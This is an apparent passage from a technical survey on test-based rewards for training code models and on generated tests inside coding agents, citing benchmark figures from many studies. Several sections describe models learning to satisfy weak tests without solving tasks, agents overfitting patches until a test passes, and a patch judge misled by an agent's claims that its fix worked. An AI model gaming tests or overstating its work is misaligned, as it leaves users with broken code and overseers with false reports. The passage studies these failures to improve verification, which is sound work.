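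Because of the extra factor, the kind of error the tests make also matters. Suppose one suite rejects 70% of correct programs and accepts no faulty ones, while another accepts all correct programs and 70% of faulty ones. Both have an a − b of 0.3, but on a task the model solves 20% of the time, the first suite's signal is 1.8 times as strong as the second's. This may help explain a result from *Rate or Fate?* that Gupta and Joshi report. With a − b at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. It scored 20.8 with accurate rewards, so a slower start can mean a worse model if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

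Smaller reward errors can have little effect on training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of small Python tasks, adding new random errors to the rewards throughout training. Average reward on validation tasks stayed within about 1 percentage point of the error-free run at error rates of up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. They also show that clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, makes simple scaling arguments like the one above less exact.

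### Faulty programs that pass every time

Real tests repeat the same errors instead of erring at random. If a suite checks only that an order of 30 costs 5 to ship and an order of 80 ships free, the shipping function that mistakenly uses `>` in place of `>=` passes on every attempt.

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes program y, and q(y) the probability that y passes. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)q(y) over all programs, so training treats a faulty program with q(y) = 1 the same as a correct one. If a group contains both versions of the shipping function, both earn the same reward, and training doesn't favor the correct one. If only faulty programs pass, all the positive reward reinforces the fault. A fault-enforcing test is worse because it rewards the faulty version and penalizes the correct one.

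More generally, a model under training can learn to satisfy its tests without solving the task.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) compared wrongful rejections with wrongful acceptances on arithmetic tasks. Consistent wrongful rejections had much the same effect as random errors. Consistent wrongful acceptances sometimes did far more harm, and the overall error rate didn't predict how much. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate checker, but stalled at 64.3% with one pattern of wrongful acceptances and fell to 0.6% with another. The harm depended largely on how often the model already produced the kind of answer that the checker wrongly accepted.

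#### Training on a weak benchmark suite

The errors in that experiment were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in an existing test suite. MBPP has about three handwritten tests per task, and the EvalPlus project generated about 105 more for each. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on 250 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with only the extra tests, then scored both on the extra tests for tasks that neither had trained on. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five 400-step runs for each set of tests, and Zhang set its criteria in advance.

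The weak tests rewarded faulty programs. Over the five runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang checked all of them and found that 48% were wrong, while most of the others had failed because of defects in the extra tests or similar causes. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, all the programs that passed them failed the extra tests.

Yet the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common.

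This is reassuring only for small models and short training runs. Both copies improved by 1.6 to 2.9 points over the untrained model, so bad tests had little gain to reduce, and a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizable part of it. A larger model trained for longer might find and repeat more of the faulty programs that pass the tests.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce more bad rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones. This share correlated at 0.80 with each task's share of bad rewards during training. The check takes little compute, but it requires a stronger test suite, and anyone who has one could train on it instead.

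### Better inputs with trusted outputs

Two 2025 projects, HardTests and CodeContests+, tried to provide test suites for competition problems. In both, a model writes the inputs and human-written programs supply the outputs, so their datasets differ from older ones mainly in which inputs they test and how they check them.

#### HardTests

HARDTESTGEN, the method that He and colleagues used to build HardTests, has GPT-4o produce inputs in several ways:

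1. It writes ten small inputs directly.
2. It writes a program that generates random inputs within the task's limits. If the task has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, it writes one generator for each answer.
3. It describes flawed solutions, such as one that tries every possibility, and writes generators for inputs on which they would fail or run too slowly.

GPT-4o also writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the task's rules. HARDTESTGEN then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the valid inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it uses the outputs they agree on. For about a quarter of the problems, more than one output can be right, so GPT-4o writes a program to compare answers. The resulting tests cover 26,600 problems and cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

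He et al. evaluated the tests on programs whose correctness they knew from the competition sites' own tests. The table covers programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. "Correct among passing" is the chance that a passing program is correct. TACO and CodeContests are older datasets.

| Tests | Correct among passing | Acceptance rate | Correct among passing, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
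| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

Directly written inputs were the worst at exposing faults, even though their expected outputs came from human solutions. These inputs are small, so a program that gives correct outputs but runs too slowly still passes, and 30% of the incorrect programs by the three models in the study failed because they were too slow. On the hardest problems, even the full suite would give 44% of its rewards to incorrect programs. A 7-billion-parameter model rarely solves such problems, so most of the programs tested are faulty. HardTests' advantage in precision over TACO did not extend to programs written by people. About 79% of those that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 81% for TACO, although HardTests still accepted more of the correct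 ones.

To see whether this affects training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. They evaluated both trained models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

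The differences in the first column are only one to three problems. The second column is stronger evidence, with 68 problems solved after training on HardTests and 60 after training on TACO's tests. But the comparison used the best version of each model from the first 100 steps, so it shows little about longer training.

#### CodeContests+

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tests for 11,690 problems from the CodeContests dataset. One model-driven agent writes a generator program and about 20 commands that produce different kinds of input. A second agent writes a validator that checks whether each input follows the problem's rules. When an input breaks a rule, the first agent receives the validator's message and revises its generator. The validator must also accept the sample inputs in the problem statement. This catches a validator that is too strict, but no automatic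 check catches one that omits a rule.

When Wang and colleagues ran the validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests, only 67% of the inputs were valid. They then ran both sets of tests on 1.72 million programs that contestants had submitted, each with a known verdict. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the original tests accepted at most 10% of correct programs. This was partly because of the invalid inputs, and partly because many of these problems allow several right answers but the original tests accepted only one. Problems with such tests are mostly useless for training when the tests serve as rewards, because nearly every program fails.

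The new tests nearly doubled the number of problems with acceptance and rejection rates of at least 90%. Even a version with 25 tests per problem had over 80% more such problems than the original, which averaged 101 tests. Valid inputs and a fair comparison of outputs evidently mattered more than additional tests.

The effect on training was again smaller than the effect on test quality. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with each set of tests. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised the share of solved problems from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. Scores rose at every difficulty level, but averaging 15 answers per problem doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed.

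### Tests built from nearly correct programs

HARDTESTGEN asks a model to imagine flawed solutions. RobustTests, which Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, presented in August 2026, starts from actual faulty programs. It works as follows:

1. A model writes many faulty programs for a problem. RobustTests keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, and drops any that fail the same tests as another.
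2. A model reads batches of these programs and writes tests meant to make at least one of them fail.
3. A validator removes inputs that break the task's rules, and the reference solution supplies the correct outputs.
4. RobustTests keeps a test only if at least one faulty program fails it.
5. It groups tests that fail similar sets of faulty programs and picks representatives from each group, so that the final suite covers different mistakes.

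The method resembles using mutants to guide test writing, except that the faults come from whole programs that a model wrote rather than from small edits to a correct program.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems of medium difficulty, with about 40 tests per problem from each method.

| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model, then checked against the reference | 65.8% | 35.4% |
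| HardTests method | 65.3% | 35.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 35.6% |
| CodeContests-O, a newer version revised using execution results | 66.2% | 36.4% |
| RobustTests, same all-or-nothing reward | 67.8% | 38.5% |
| RobustTests with partial credit | 68.4% | 38.5% |

The reported gain of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench includes the effect of a change in the reward. When every method uses the same reward, RobustTests leads by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Removing either the new tests or the selection step lowered the score to about 67%, and removing both lowered it to the CodeContests+ score. The first three rows are almost identical, so the large advantage that HardTests showed in detecting faulty programs did not carry over to this larger model.

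#### Partial credit

The validator rejected as invalid about 30% of the tests that the model first wrote, but the researchers found that about 10% of the tests it accepted were also invalid. If such errors were independent, only about 1.5% of 40-test suites would have no invalid tests. Training with an all-or-nothing reward worked anyway, so the errors probably cluster in certain problems, or correct programs often happen to agree with the reference on invalid inputs.

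RobustTests reduces the damage from incorrect tests by giving partial credit. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passes. Suppose that one test in 40 wrongly rejects every correct program. With an all-or-nothing reward, every program in the group scores 0, so the task provides no training signal. With partial credit, a correct program scores 0.0975 and a faulty one that fails ten more tests scores 0.0725. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, this tiny difference still produces a full-strength signal.

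This would explain why the size of the partial credit hardly mattered in the experiments, as long as it wasn't zero. It also fits the finding that partial credit helped more when the tests were worse, adding 1.2 points to the LiveCodeBench score without the validator and 0.6 points with it.

### Training one model to write programs and tests

In the projects described so far, the test writer doesn't learn from the code-writing model being trained. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained a single model to write both code and tests, using a method called Test Cases Scaling. Their September 2026 experiments use 6,318 problems from TACO, each with a reference solution and at least 50 tests.

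Throughout training, the model writes programs and earns a reward of 1 for each program that passes the dataset's tests. The model's own tests never decide this reward, so a mistake in one of them can't teach it to write a faulty program. Recent programs go into a temporary store, and the model also practices writing a test for each of them, in two stages:

1. In the first stage, the model sees a problem and one of its recent programs and writes one input with its expected output. It earns a reward if the reference solution returns that output and the test isn't a copy of an example in the problem statement.
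2. Once about 75% of its tests earn this reward, the store is emptied and from then on accepts only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests. The model now earns a reward only if the reference solution passes its test and the faulty program fails it.

Here is what the four tests from the start of the report would earn if the model were shown the shipping function with `>`.

| Test | First stage | Second stage |
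|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 0 (fault-revealing) | 1 | 1 |
| 80 gives 0 (weak) | 1 | 0 |
| 50 gives 5 (fault-enforcing) | 0 | 0 |
| 30 gives 4 (invalid) | 0 | 0 |

The second stage rewards only tests that reveal a fault. Starting with this stage doesn't work well, because a weak model almost never writes such a test and so has almost no rewards to learn from. The first stage therefore gives the model an easier goal, which is to write tests with correct expected answers.

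After training, the model writes 16 or 32 programs for a new problem and one test for each program. Xu and colleagues then select the program that passes the most tests. Their bound on the chance of a wrong choice resembles the one for majority voting among tests, but it holds only if tests that reveal faults are more common than tests with wrong answers.

#### What each kind of training added

The table compares versions of the smaller of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. "Selected" means that the model chose among its programs using its own tests.

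| Training | TACO, one program | TACO, selected | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.8% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Programs only | 11.2% | 11.9% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| Tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 27.5% |

Most of the improvement in single programs came from ordinary training on programs. Training the model to write tests as well raised those scores by only 1 to 2 points, but it made the model much better at selecting correct programs. A model trained only on programs wrote better ones but did not get much better at telling which were right. Training on tests also improved program writing slightly, even when the model earned no reward for its programs.

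On TACO, the 7-billion-parameter version improved from 14.4% to 24.1% with one program and from 18.7% to 35.4% with selection. On LiveCodeBench, it improved from 28.6% to 37.0% with one program and from 43.0% to 48.8% with selection. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed collection of programs and checked tests that reveal faults reached 27.3% on TACO with selection, so learning from the model's current mistakes seems to have helped.

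The second stage did not improve accuracy with a single program per problem. The 7B model solved 24.2% of TACO problems with only the first stage and 24.1% with the full method. The second stage raised the score from 36.7% to 39.4% when the model chose among 16 programs using one official test per problem. When the model had only its own tests, writing four per program instead of one added another 1 to 2 points.

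Before training, the 7B model solved 46.0% of LiveCodeBench problems when it selected programs with the two or three human-written tests that come with each problem, and 43.0% when it used all of its own tests. Using both sets gave 46.2%.

Both models are small and old by current standards, and stronger ones may write much better tests before any of this training. Training also requires a reference solution. The reward formulas don't check whether an input obeys the task's rules, so a test on an invalid input can earn a reward if the model correctly predicts the reference solution's output.

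### Judges that don't run the code

Another way to score programs is to train a model to read them and pick the correct one. Once trained, the model needs neither tests nor an environment for running the code. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained such judges on lists of two to five programs, exactly one of which was correct. Each judge reasoned about the programs and was rewarded for picking the correct one.

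| Size of judge | Correct choices, clearly faulty alternatives | Correct choices, nearly correct alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 32% | 32% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 50% | 41% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 53% |
| 14 billion | 88% | 67% |

The faulty programs in the first column of results failed at least half of their tests, while those in the second passed 70% to 90%. A test suite with correct expected answers easily rejects both groups, because one failed test is enough. But a judge has to find the mistake by reading the program, which is hardest when the mistake is small.

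The comparison favors tests, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues used test results to decide which programs were correct. They took the tests from CodeContests+ and kept only problems with acceptance and rejection rates above 90%. A judge trained this way still depends on the quality of the generated tests, because any faulty program that passes them is labeled correct in the judge's training data.

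Training the 14B judge cost about $37 per step. A method that learned from a fixed set of comparisons cost about a fifth as much and did equally well on nearly correct programs, but its average over all the evaluations was almost 7 points lower. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured how well the judges ranked programs. They didn't use the judges to train a code-writing model, which they considered too expensive and too noisy a measure, so the results don't show whether a model would improve with a judge's verdicts as its reward.

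## Generated tests inside coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. To fix a bug, it starts with a copy of the project's code and an issue, which is a user's report of a problem. It searches the files, edits some of them, runs the program and submits its changes as a patch.

On benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, the agent can't see the official tests used to evaluate its patch, and outside benchmarks such tests usually don't exist yet. The project's existing tests are little help in checking for the reported fault, since they passed while it was there. The agent therefore has to write its own checks and decide when they provide enough evidence to stop. If a check has the wrong expected output, the agent may submit a faulty patch or break a correct one.

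### How much agents test

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how six models tested their work on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All six used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run shell commands. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether and how to do so. The researchers counted the tasks on which a model created at least one new Python test file.

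| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the top solve rate while writing almost no test files, and the three models that most often wrote test files solved the fewest tasks. But the models differ in many other ways, so the table can't show whether testing helped any of them. Within a single model, writing test files had little connection with solving the task. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, wrote them for about 98% of the tasks it solved and about 98% of those it didn't.

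The researchers then changed the prompt for four of the models, asking two to write a test file and two to write none.

| Model | Request | Tasks solved before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359, then 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371, then 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317, then 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300, then 291 | −33% |

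None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, while the savings for the last two models are large. These results don't prove that the test files were useless, because the 95% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of 6 points would matter to anyone using the model.

The study can't establish cause for other reasons too. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and some of the original runs used an older release of mini-SWE-agent. With the changed prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 new tasks and failed 27 that it had solved before, which could be ordinary variation between runs. Counting new test files also leaves out other kinds of testing, such as running the project's existing tests or typing a short check on the command line.

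#### Printing instead of checking

Many of the test files did little checking. In the files from the five models that wrote them regularly, Chen and colleagues found 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. For the shipping function, the two kinds of statement look like this:

```
print(shipping(50))
assert shipping(50) == 0
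```

An agent must state an expected result to write an assertion but not to write a print statement, so print statements are convenient for finding out how unfamiliar code behaves. Most of the printed values were returned results, intermediate values or the contents of objects. Chen and colleagues see the test files partly as a way for agents to understand the program.

However, a print statement can't fail, so the agent has to read the output and judge whether it is correct. The oracle is then the model's own opinion at that moment. An agent that has misread "from 50" as "above 50" will see a 5 and accept it. The file also records no expected answer for a developer to check later.

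### A separate agent to write the test

Keeping the test writer away from the code raised the share of faults detected from about 14% to about 25% in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, built a similar separation into a repair system, which they presented in September 2026. It works as follows:

1. A test agent reads the issue and the unrepaired code. It writes a test and the command that runs it, without seeing any patch.
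2. The control software runs the test on the unrepaired code, where it has to run properly and fail. The test agent gets five attempts. If none succeeds, the repair agent's first patch goes straight to the official tests.
3. A repair agent writes a patch from the issue, and the software runs the test on it.
4. If the patch fails, the repair agent receives the output but not the test's code, and can revise the patch up to five times. It may also submit a patch that still fails if it thinks the test is wrong. Once a patch passes, the software submits it.

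The test stays frozen throughout, so the repair agent can't make a patch pass by weakening the test.

One task, from Django, required the program to raise an error when an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch didn't check the type of an empty list. The test agent had written a test for this input. After seeing the failure, the repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the new patch passed. If the agent that wrote the first patch had also written the test, it could easily have overlooked empty lists there too.

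#### Good tests help and bad ones do harm

Tao and colleagues used the open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B for both roles, then replaced its tests with tests from other sources. The second column shows how often a test failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the official fix. The other columns show the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three repair runs.

| Source of the test | Fails before, passes on official fix | Solved by original repair agent | Solved by trained repair agent |
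|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests written by the original Qwen model lowered the agent's success rate from 61.2% without tests to 57.3%. The agent submits its first patch unchanged if it passes the test, so a test can affect the result only by causing a revision. Revisions therefore broke correct patches more often than they fixed faulty ones, for a net loss of about 20 of the 500 tasks.

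Tests written by GPT-5.6-sol produced half the gain in tasks solved that the official tests did. The same was true when GPT-5.6 also did the repairs. It solved 81.5% of tasks without tests, 85.7% with its own tests and 89.7% with the official ones.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6's tests raised the share of solved tasks only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test aimed at one behavior covers too little of these tasks. The median SWE-bench Pro task has three official tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified.

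Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests that OpenAI criticized are too strict, which may also explain part of the gap between 62.3% and 73.4%. Feedback from such a test gives the repair agent information that no test writer could have learned from the issue, so even a perfect test writer could not close that part of the gap.

#### Training the two agents

The test agent first learned from 5,000 recorded sessions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its success rate from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of sessions did not improve the rate further. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The agent received a reward only if its test failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the official fix, and a larger reward if the test also separated correct from incorrect patches by other agents. Although the training used only Python, the agent did about as well on Rust (66.7%) and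 C++ (58.3%), but it did much worse on C (26.1%) and Java (2.4%).

The researchers trained one version of the repair agent with official tests and another with generated tests. When both used the trained test agent's tests, the first solved 72.6% of the tasks and the second solved 70.9%. The reward formula may explain the difference. A correct patch normally earned 1.0 or 1.5, but it earned only 0.1 if a faulty generated test rejected it, the same as a wrong patch that failed the test. The difference of eight or nine tasks is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the other results.

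With both agents trained, the system scored 11.4 points higher than the original repair agent alone. Training the repair agent accounts for 7.1 points of the gain, and adding the tests accounts for 4.3. Tao and colleagues point out that the full system uses more computation, so a fair comparison would give the lone repair agent a larger computation budget.

### Why failing before the fix isn't enough

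A test of the reported fault has to fail on the unrepaired code, because a test that passes there doesn't show whether the fault has been repaired. But a test can also fail because its expected answer is wrong, as the invalid test (30 gives 4) does on the faulty shipping function.

This requirement therefore has the opposite effect to the pass-only filter of many test generators. It removes the weak and fault-enforcing tests and keeps the invalid ones, which then fail on every correct patch. Running each test on the official fix would identify the invalid tests, but someone repairing a new fault doesn't have that fix.

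Even a test that fails before the official fix and passes after it can accept a wrong patch. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, which printed some fractions without necessary brackets, which changed their meaning. The official fix corrects the rule for adding brackets. A wrong patch simplifies the expression first, so the problem disappears from the reported example but the rule stays broken. This patch fails a test that requires the exact correct output, but passes one that requires only that the output differ from the old, faulty output.

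To measure how much this matters, the researchers collected tests from four test-writing tools and had a model write plausible but wrong variants of each official fix. They split the tests that failed before the official fix and passed after it into two equal groups: "lax" tests, which accepted a larger share of the wrong variants that the official tests rejected, and "rigorous" tests, which accepted a smaller share. "Misaligned" tests didn't follow this fail-then-pass pattern, mostly because they rejected the official fix. An agent running GPT-5-mini then attempted each task with and without the test.

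| Kind of test | Solved without the test | Solved with the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 points |
| Lax | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0 |
| Misaligned | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 points |

Only the rigorous tests helped. The rigorous and lax tests came from tasks of similar difficulty, judging by the results without a test, so easier tasks don't explain the gain.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* also presents CoHarden, a tool that tries to make tests more rigorous without using the official fix. The agent must write a test before it can edit any code, then writes a patch. A model makes flawed variants of the patch, and the agent tightens the test to catch those that still pass. With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden raised the share of solved tasks from 61.4% to 69.4% and the cost per task from $0.56 to $0.84. Leaving out either the early test or the tightening removed nearly all of the gain.

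#### Tests judged on 82,579 patches

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran generated tests on a much larger and more natural set of patches, which coding agents had written for 619 tasks. Based on the official tests, 27,749 of these patches were correct and 54,830 were incorrect. Twelve agents then wrote tests for the same tasks. In the last column, a suite counts only if it failed on the unrepaired code, passed on the official fix and correctly classified every other patch for the task.

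| Test writer | Fails before, passes on official fix | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | No wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The last column is a harsh standard, since the average task has 133 patches and a single mistake fails it. The acceptance rates are more worrying for everyday use. If half of an agent's patches were correct, at least 81% of those that passed GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be correct, but about a third of those that didn't pass would be correct too. An agent that revises its patch after every failure would often be changing code that was already correct.

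GPT-5.6-sol did better in the ExecCritic experiment, where 87.8% of its tests failed before the official fix and passed after it. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of tasks. Lu and colleagues removed tasks for which a varied group of agents consistently wrote tests that met this requirement, so their figures describe difficult issues.

One example comes from the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed before the official fix and passed after it. But the test also required an error when the setting was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a correct patch. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. The issue doesn't mention the order either, so it is debatable whether accepting that patch was a mistake.

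Learning to write better tests may also make a model better at repairs. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on recorded repair sessions alone, and other copies on test-writing sessions as well. The copy trained only on repairs solved 67.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding test-writing sessions chosen only by the before-and-after requirement raised this to 69.5%, and adding the same amount of data chosen by how well the tests judged patches raised it to 70.2%. Most of the gain came from adding test-writing sessions rather than from how they were chosen, and some of it may come from more training.

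### Separate agents can still make related mistakes

A test agent that never sees the patch still reads the same issue as the repair agent, so both can misunderstand it in the same way. Tao and colleagues state that their agents are independent in what they see and which files they may change, but not statistically. Shared errors therefore still limit how much confidence passing tests can give.

In a rough comparison based on data in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent that wrote both the test and the patch got both wrong on 19.9% of the tasks, against the 10.6% expected if the errors had been independent. The patch was wrong on 72% of the tasks where the test was wrong, and on 26% of those where the test met the before-and-after requirement.

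When separate tools wrote the tests, the gap was smaller but still there. A repair agent that was given no tests failed on 56% of the tasks with a misaligned test and on 32% of the others. The tests can't have caused these failures, so the issues themselves were probably harder or less clear, which would make mistakes more likely in both the test and the patch. The comparison is approximate because the separate tests came from four tools and many tasks appear more than once. But it suggests that tests from a separate agent are least reliable on the tasks that the repair agent is most likely to fail without them.

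### Choosing among several patches

Agents can also write several patches for one issue and use tests to choose between them. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025, *R2E-Gym*) had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times. They first discarded patches that failed more of the project's existing tests than the best patch did, then counted how many generated tests each remaining patch passed. They also trained a judge, a model that reads the patch and the record of the agent's work and estimates the probability that the patch is correct.

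| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Judge and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| A perfect choice every time | 64.4% |

Generated tests added 3.6 points to the combination of the judge and the existing tests, but on their own they left many ties. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports the same weakness. A patch's test score is a whole number and the judge's score is a probability between 0 and 1, so adding them keeps the order set by the tests and uses the judge only to break ties.

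The judge relies partly on what the agent wrote about its work, which can mislead it. When Jain and colleagues trained a judge on the patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case, the judge approved a wrong patch, giving most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked. Tests don't have this problem, but for a small group of tasks, up to 10% of the generated tests passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

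Other systems handle unreliable tests differently. Two earlier repair systems, Agentless and CodeMonkeys, use tests to choose patches without assessing the tests themselves, according to *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025). The tool in that paper, e-Otter++, uses five common candidate patches to help choose a test. In Google's approach, described in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), the agent submits a valid fix with a valid test if it has one, otherwise a valid fix without a valid test, and if it has neither, nothing.

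The project's older tests can also help check patches. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, had a model guess which functions an issue concerns and then selected a small set of existing tests that run them. Adding these tests to three repair systems increased the number of issues resolved by 8.0% to 12.9%. The tests can show that a patch has broken something else, though not that it has fixed the reported fault. Their expected answers don't depend on anyone's reading of the new issue.

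### Patches that fit the test and not the issue

Researchers call a patch overfitted when it passes the available tests but is wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term to work by Smith and colleagues on automatic program repair that predates language models. Generated tests increase the risk of overfitting because the tests themselves may be too narrow or mistaken.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often patches that pass a generated test fail the official evaluation. For each of 449 tasks, they ran one generated test on one patch, both written by the same model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the official evaluation. With GPT-4o, 176 passed and 58 of them (33.0%) failed. Both models are old, and the rates would probably be lower for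 current ones.

The researchers then let the models revise the code or the test when a patch failed the generated test. After revision, 22 more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the official evaluation. One of the other eight had already been correct before revision, and two other correct patches became incorrect, so the net gain was five solved tasks. The overall share of overfitted patches rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

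In one of these tasks, Django's administration pages displayed stored data in Python's notation, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, instead of JSON, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked only this example. The revised patch converted the data to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder meant for empty values. It passed the generated test but failed the official tests, which also include data that can't be converted and that the page should show in Python's notation.

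Hiding the test from the models made little difference. When they were told only whether the test had passed, 8 of Claude's 14 newly passing patches were still wrong, as were 11 of GPT-4o's 16. A model can arrive at a narrow patch by trying changes until one passes. Revising against the official tests worked much better, though 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's then broke behavior that older tests check.

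These rates are measured against the official tests, which also miss faults. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests, not just those in the files that the official fix had changed, and found that between 7.2% and 8.4% of the patches that had passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. About one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents failed the stronger tests, and the leading score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the new tests may be too strict, as generated tests often are, but if even half of those rejections are right, many wrong patches have passed both the agent's own checks and the official tests.

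## Generated tests in human code review

A patch can pass both an agent's own tests and a benchmark's official tests and still be wrong, so a person usually reviews a change before it is merged. A generated test may be quicker to review than the code it tests. For example, a reviewer who knows that an order of exactly 50 ships free can see that `shipping(50) == 0` is right without reading the function. If they don't know the rule, they can't judge the test, but reading it might alert them to a case they hadn't considered.

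### Confirming tests to clarify a request

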